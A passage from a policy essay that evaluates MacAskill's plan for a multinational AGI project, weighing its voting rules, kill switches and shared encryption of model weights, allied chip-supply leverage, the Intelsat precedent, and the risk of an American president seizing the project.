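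The partners could not pass anything without the United States, however. All the other members together would have at most 48 per cent of the votes, too few even for a simple majority. The draft treaty lists enforcement of the organisation's agreements among the major decisions, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. In the EU, by contrast, the accused state has no vote under Article 7, and Hungary's vote was too small to stop the EU from withholding money from it.

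One line in the draft might cover repression at home. Members and countries in good standing receive commitments that nobody will use AI to violate a country's sovereignty or "to persecute people on its own soil". This could mean only that the project will not persecute people in other countries, or it could also bar each government from using AI to persecute its own citizens. Even on the broader reading, the partners would need American votes to find that the United States had broken the promise.

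The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not how a member's police may use it afterwards. A simple majority, and therefore the United States, would decide that unless limits built into the model already settled it.

Drafters could copy Article 7 and bar an accused member from voting. But if the United States were barred, the eight partners would hold only 15 of the remaining 48 votes. The other 33 could belong to countries outside the original group, including China, which MacAskill wants to encourage to join. The partners could keep the judgement among the founders by also requiring six of the eight to agree. Washington would probably reject this clause, since MacAskill assumes that it would not accept less influence than his plan gives it.

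### Would the physical safeguards hold?

Partners can block a decision only if the United States cannot go ahead without them. MacAskill's physical safeguards are meant to stop it from doing so, for example if the American government seized the data centres after the project had built AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed.

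MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a simple case, three holders each get a point on the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, 7. The points are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. A single holder learns nothing useful, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The United States and four compliant partners would therefore be unable to decrypt the weights.

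The method protects the weights only until six founders agree to use them. Chips need the weights in readable form to run a model, so whoever controls the building can then try to copy them. Some processors make copying much harder by decrypting data only inside the chip and blocking altered software. But American companies design most AI chips, and a government that physically holds the machines could keep trying to break their protection. Once it had a copy, it could run the model even if the partners withdrew their consent.

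A president who planned to seize the data centres could disable the switches first. The switches on American soil would be behind American guards, and he could plausibly call them a security risk, because a hacker who reached one could stop the whole project. The partners could require the equipment to send them a signal every hour, so they would notice if someone disconnected it. If the signal stopped, they would have to decide within hours whether to shut down everything they could still reach, while Washington assured them that the cause was a technical fault.

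In a footnote to the version that Forethought posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. He offers a milder alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. If the partners kept their chips at home, destroying them would hurt the partners more than the United States. For example, if the United States had 50 units of computing power and the partners together had 50, the United States would still have its 50 afterward and the partners would have none. They would also have lost their best means of matching American power, which is the protection that Bengio's network of laboratories relies on.

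The United States could also build a replacement for the shared AI. MacAskill's project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the shared AI, and most of the engineers who knew how to build it would work for American firms. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act allows the president to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of supplies and facilities. Whether he could use it to take over AI development without Congress or the courts is disputed. If he could, the partners' refusal to decrypt the weights would force him to spend time and money on another training run but would not deny him the AI permanently.

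### Has any ally cut off Washington's chips?

A government needs chips to build its own AI, and the United States depends on other countries for them. MacAskill lists cutting off the supply of chips and chip-making machines among the threats partners could use to bring the United States into the project. They could also threaten to supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI or build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI". In principle they could use the same threats later to make the United States keep its promises.

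| Supplier | What it provides | Founder in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits on chips; no other company makes the most advanced kind | Yes |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Yes |
| Japan | Chemicals, silicon wafers and other chip-making equipment | Yes |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory in AI chips | Yes |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips | No |

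No allied government is known to have withheld chips or chip-making equipment from the United States to change American policy, but Washington regularly pressures the suppliers. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it also limited exports of some older ones. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), an American bill called the MATCH Act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making tools in China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment.

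The Dutch government has objected strongly to a US bill that would curb ASML's sales to China. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from China. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that the Dutch would consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill became law. But the Dutch are defending ASML's right to sell to China, and have not threatened to restrict its sales to American customers. In June, while Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the bill in Washington, the Netherlands joined an American chip pact.

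An embargo would be hard to aim at the United States alone. Companies such as Nvidia design their chips in California, but TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with ASML's machines. To cut off the supply of chips to American data centres, the Dutch would have to stop supplying Taiwan as well. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could halt production of those machines in return.

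The United States could also retaliate outside the chip trade. *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and other tariffs to EU concessions on digital regulation. The EU has a law against this kind of pressure, the anti-coercion instrument, that lets it restrict a country's access to the EU market. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the EU considered using it against American tariffs but decided not to, then discussed it again as a last resort over Greenland.

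An embargo would also stop only new chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of computing power, adds 60 in a normal year and loses 15 to wear. After a year under an embargo it would have 85 units instead of 145. That would be a serious loss in a race with China, but a president could still do a great deal of domestic surveillance with 85 units.

Taiwan has the most control over the supply but is the least free to use it, because it relies on American weapons and perhaps American forces to deter a Chinese invasion. MacAskill excludes Taiwan as a founder to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei", but it would have no founder's vote, no part of the encrypted weights and no switch.

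Governments have used supplies of this kind against other countries. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The companies found other sources and kept producing. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president offered a compromise.

The best evidence that such pressure can work on the United States comes from its rival China. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls, and the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States will therefore make concessions to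 a supplier it cannot quickly replace. But unlike Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, China does not rely on American protection.

### Intelsat, where the American share shrank

The United States once accepted a falling share of votes in a joint technology project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set out in the early 1960s to build a worldwide system of communications satellites, mainly to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for world opinion. It could have built the system alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

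The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 points from its partners, including at least some from Europe. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

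The founders treated this agreement as temporary. A new one took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and moved management of the system from the American company COMSAT to Intelsat itself. COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), its annual report to investors, puts the American share at 20.2 per cent in March 1994.

This is the best precedent for MacAskill's plan, because a dominant member gave up its majority on schedule. But everyone involved in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. The United States accepted less influence later in return for control over the first decisions. MacAskill's draft also postpones the final agreement until 2045 or five years after the project builds AGI, whichever is sooner. If AGI made the United States even more dominant, the partners would negotiate that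 agreement from a weaker position than they had when they joined. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

The fall in the United States' share of votes also exaggerates how much influence it lost. Intelsat adjusted each country's share to match its use of the satellites, and in 1985 the American regulator began to allow competing systems. By 1999 PanAmSat, which the American company Hughes mostly owned, had 19 satellites, as many as Intelsat. American customers could therefore use a system in which foreign governments had no votes.

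Congress used the size of the American market as leverage to push Intelsat to privatise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) describes Intelsat as an organisation that the United States "can influence, but not control". The committee's bill barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and required the United States to withdraw if the privatisation did not meet certain conditions. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000, and Intelsat privatised in 2001. The law may not have been decisive, since most observers already expected privatisation by 2002. Still, the United States held about a fifth of the votes and had more power over Intelsat's future than any other member.

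Intelsat is evidence that a dominant country will share decisions about a technology. But its members never tried to use it to influence American politics, so it is not evidence that sharing those decisions protects the country's courts or elections.

### Is the median leader still a safeguard?

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, express the argument about the median leader as a formula. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses, and *n* countries have to act together to make the project autocratic, the risk is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16 per cent with four countries.

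For decisions that need a simple majority, however, *n* is 1, because the United States can pass them alone, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. For major decisions, *n* is 6 if the rule about founders applies, and the risk falls to about 0.006 per cent.

The United States and the United Kingdom are both new on V-Dem's list of countries moving towards autocracy, but this is weak evidence that democracies fail together. The V-Dem Institute (2026) counts ten newcomers, and about 145 countries were not already on the list, so about 7 per cent joined. If each of the nine founders independently faced a 7 per cent risk, two or more would join the list in about one year out of eight. A decline in a country's V-Dem scores also does not prove that its leader wants to rule without limits. Washington's support for like-minded parties in allied countries is a better reason to expect their governments to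 turn authoritarian together.

The formula also counts only leaders with authoritarian impulses, but a bad American president needs only five partners to comply, for any reason. A democratic prime minister might vote with him to keep American troops in the country or to have a tariff removed. If each of the eight partners independently has a 20 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least five do is about 1 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it rises to 36 per cent. The allies' behaviour since 2025 suggests that 50 per cent is the more realistic assumption when the issue is American domestic politics, though they might be firmer about a joint project they have helped fund.

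### Would the leverage last long enough?

The partners would probably have the most leverage before the project built AGI, while the United States still needed their chips, money and researchers. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the AI then improved itself very quickly. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals without a fight. They say other countries could try to prevent this by threatening war or withholding chip-making components, but they think such threats are less likely against a multilateral project, because it could include the whole supply chain and would have fewer potential adversaries.

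Joining the coalition could therefore weaken the partners' threat to withhold supplies. One benefit MacAskill offers Washington is a commitment from the partners to deliver a certain number of chips. The partners would trade a power they hold on their own for votes and switches that work only if the United States respects them. They would still own the factories but would have to break a treaty to use them as leverage.

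Forethought warns that ASML and TSMC may not remain irreplaceable, because the United States could develop its own industry or acquire enough chips to build AGI. Its report leaves open whether the other members could hold a member to its commitments once it had gained a decisive advantage.

The EU took twelve years to suspend any of Hungary's funding over the rule of law, and partners in an AI coalition could have far less time. MacAskill thinks governments are most likely to found an international project if they believe AI could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that case, the partners might have only months to notice a takeover, agree on what it was and respond.

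AI may well progress more slowly. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that rapid improvement through software alone will be limited. Slower progress would make the partners' control over chips last longer, but also weaken the case for putting all advanced AI in one project.

The founders could save time by making permission expire. Six of the nine partners might have to renew their consent to decrypting a model every three months, rather than agree once. If the partners could not agree on a response, the AI would then stop by default. The EU's milestones for Hungary's recovery money worked similarly. The rule would work only on hardware the partners still controlled. It would also give every hesitant government a reason to renew, since refusing would shut down a system its own hospitals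 and companies might rely on.

### What can supporters say in reply?

MacAskill responds to a pessimistic reading of the historical record by arguing that the stakes would be far higher. Countries that believed AGI was close would know that they risked "total disempowerment", so he expects them to behave differently than they do today. The record partly supports this. European governments were much firmer about Greenland than about American courts, and the Council of Europe removed Russia within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. If a president controlled AGI and ignored his own courts, other governments might see him as a danger to their own countries.

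Higher stakes would also make partners more afraid of losing access, because a government that depended on the project for its economy and defence would risk more by opposing the United States than the European allies do now. Whether partners feared the president more than exclusion would probably depend on whether he threatened the partners themselves. A careful president would reassure them while he acted against his opponents at home.

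Supporters can also point out that the coalition's checks would exist from the start. The EU had to invent a way to withhold money after Orbán had taken over Hungary's institutions, and Hungary could delay the new rules. An AI coalition could agree on its rules and build its switches while the American government still wanted partners. This is the strongest reason to think that such a coalition could do better than the EU or NATO.

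But the terms Washington is likely to accept would limit those checks. MacAskill argues that the partners' threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States, which "still controls the vast majority of what happens". A president would accept such terms more readily because they would hardly constrain him. Stronger terms, such as excluding the accused member from a vote, would protect the partners better but make an agreement less likely.

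The best argument for the coalition is that it would include a check missing from an AGI project run by the American government alone. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a national project could guard against abuse: a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress, internal auditors, whistleblower protection, and plans for several emergencies, including an internal power grab. All of these would depend on American institutions. A president who controlled Congress could change the board's powers or membership, but he could not remove the leaders of partner countries such as the Netherlands and Japan. Even if the physical safeguards only delayed him, four foreign governments could still refuse to deploy a new model.

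To create that obstacle, the partners would have to help build the AI. If the safeguards failed, the partners would have given an authoritarian government money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, enabling it more than Hungary's partners ever enabled Orbán. The coalition is also less attractive if the alternative is several well-regulated private companies, because a president who wanted to misuse AI would then have to win over or coerce competing firms instead of one organisation where he held most of the votes.
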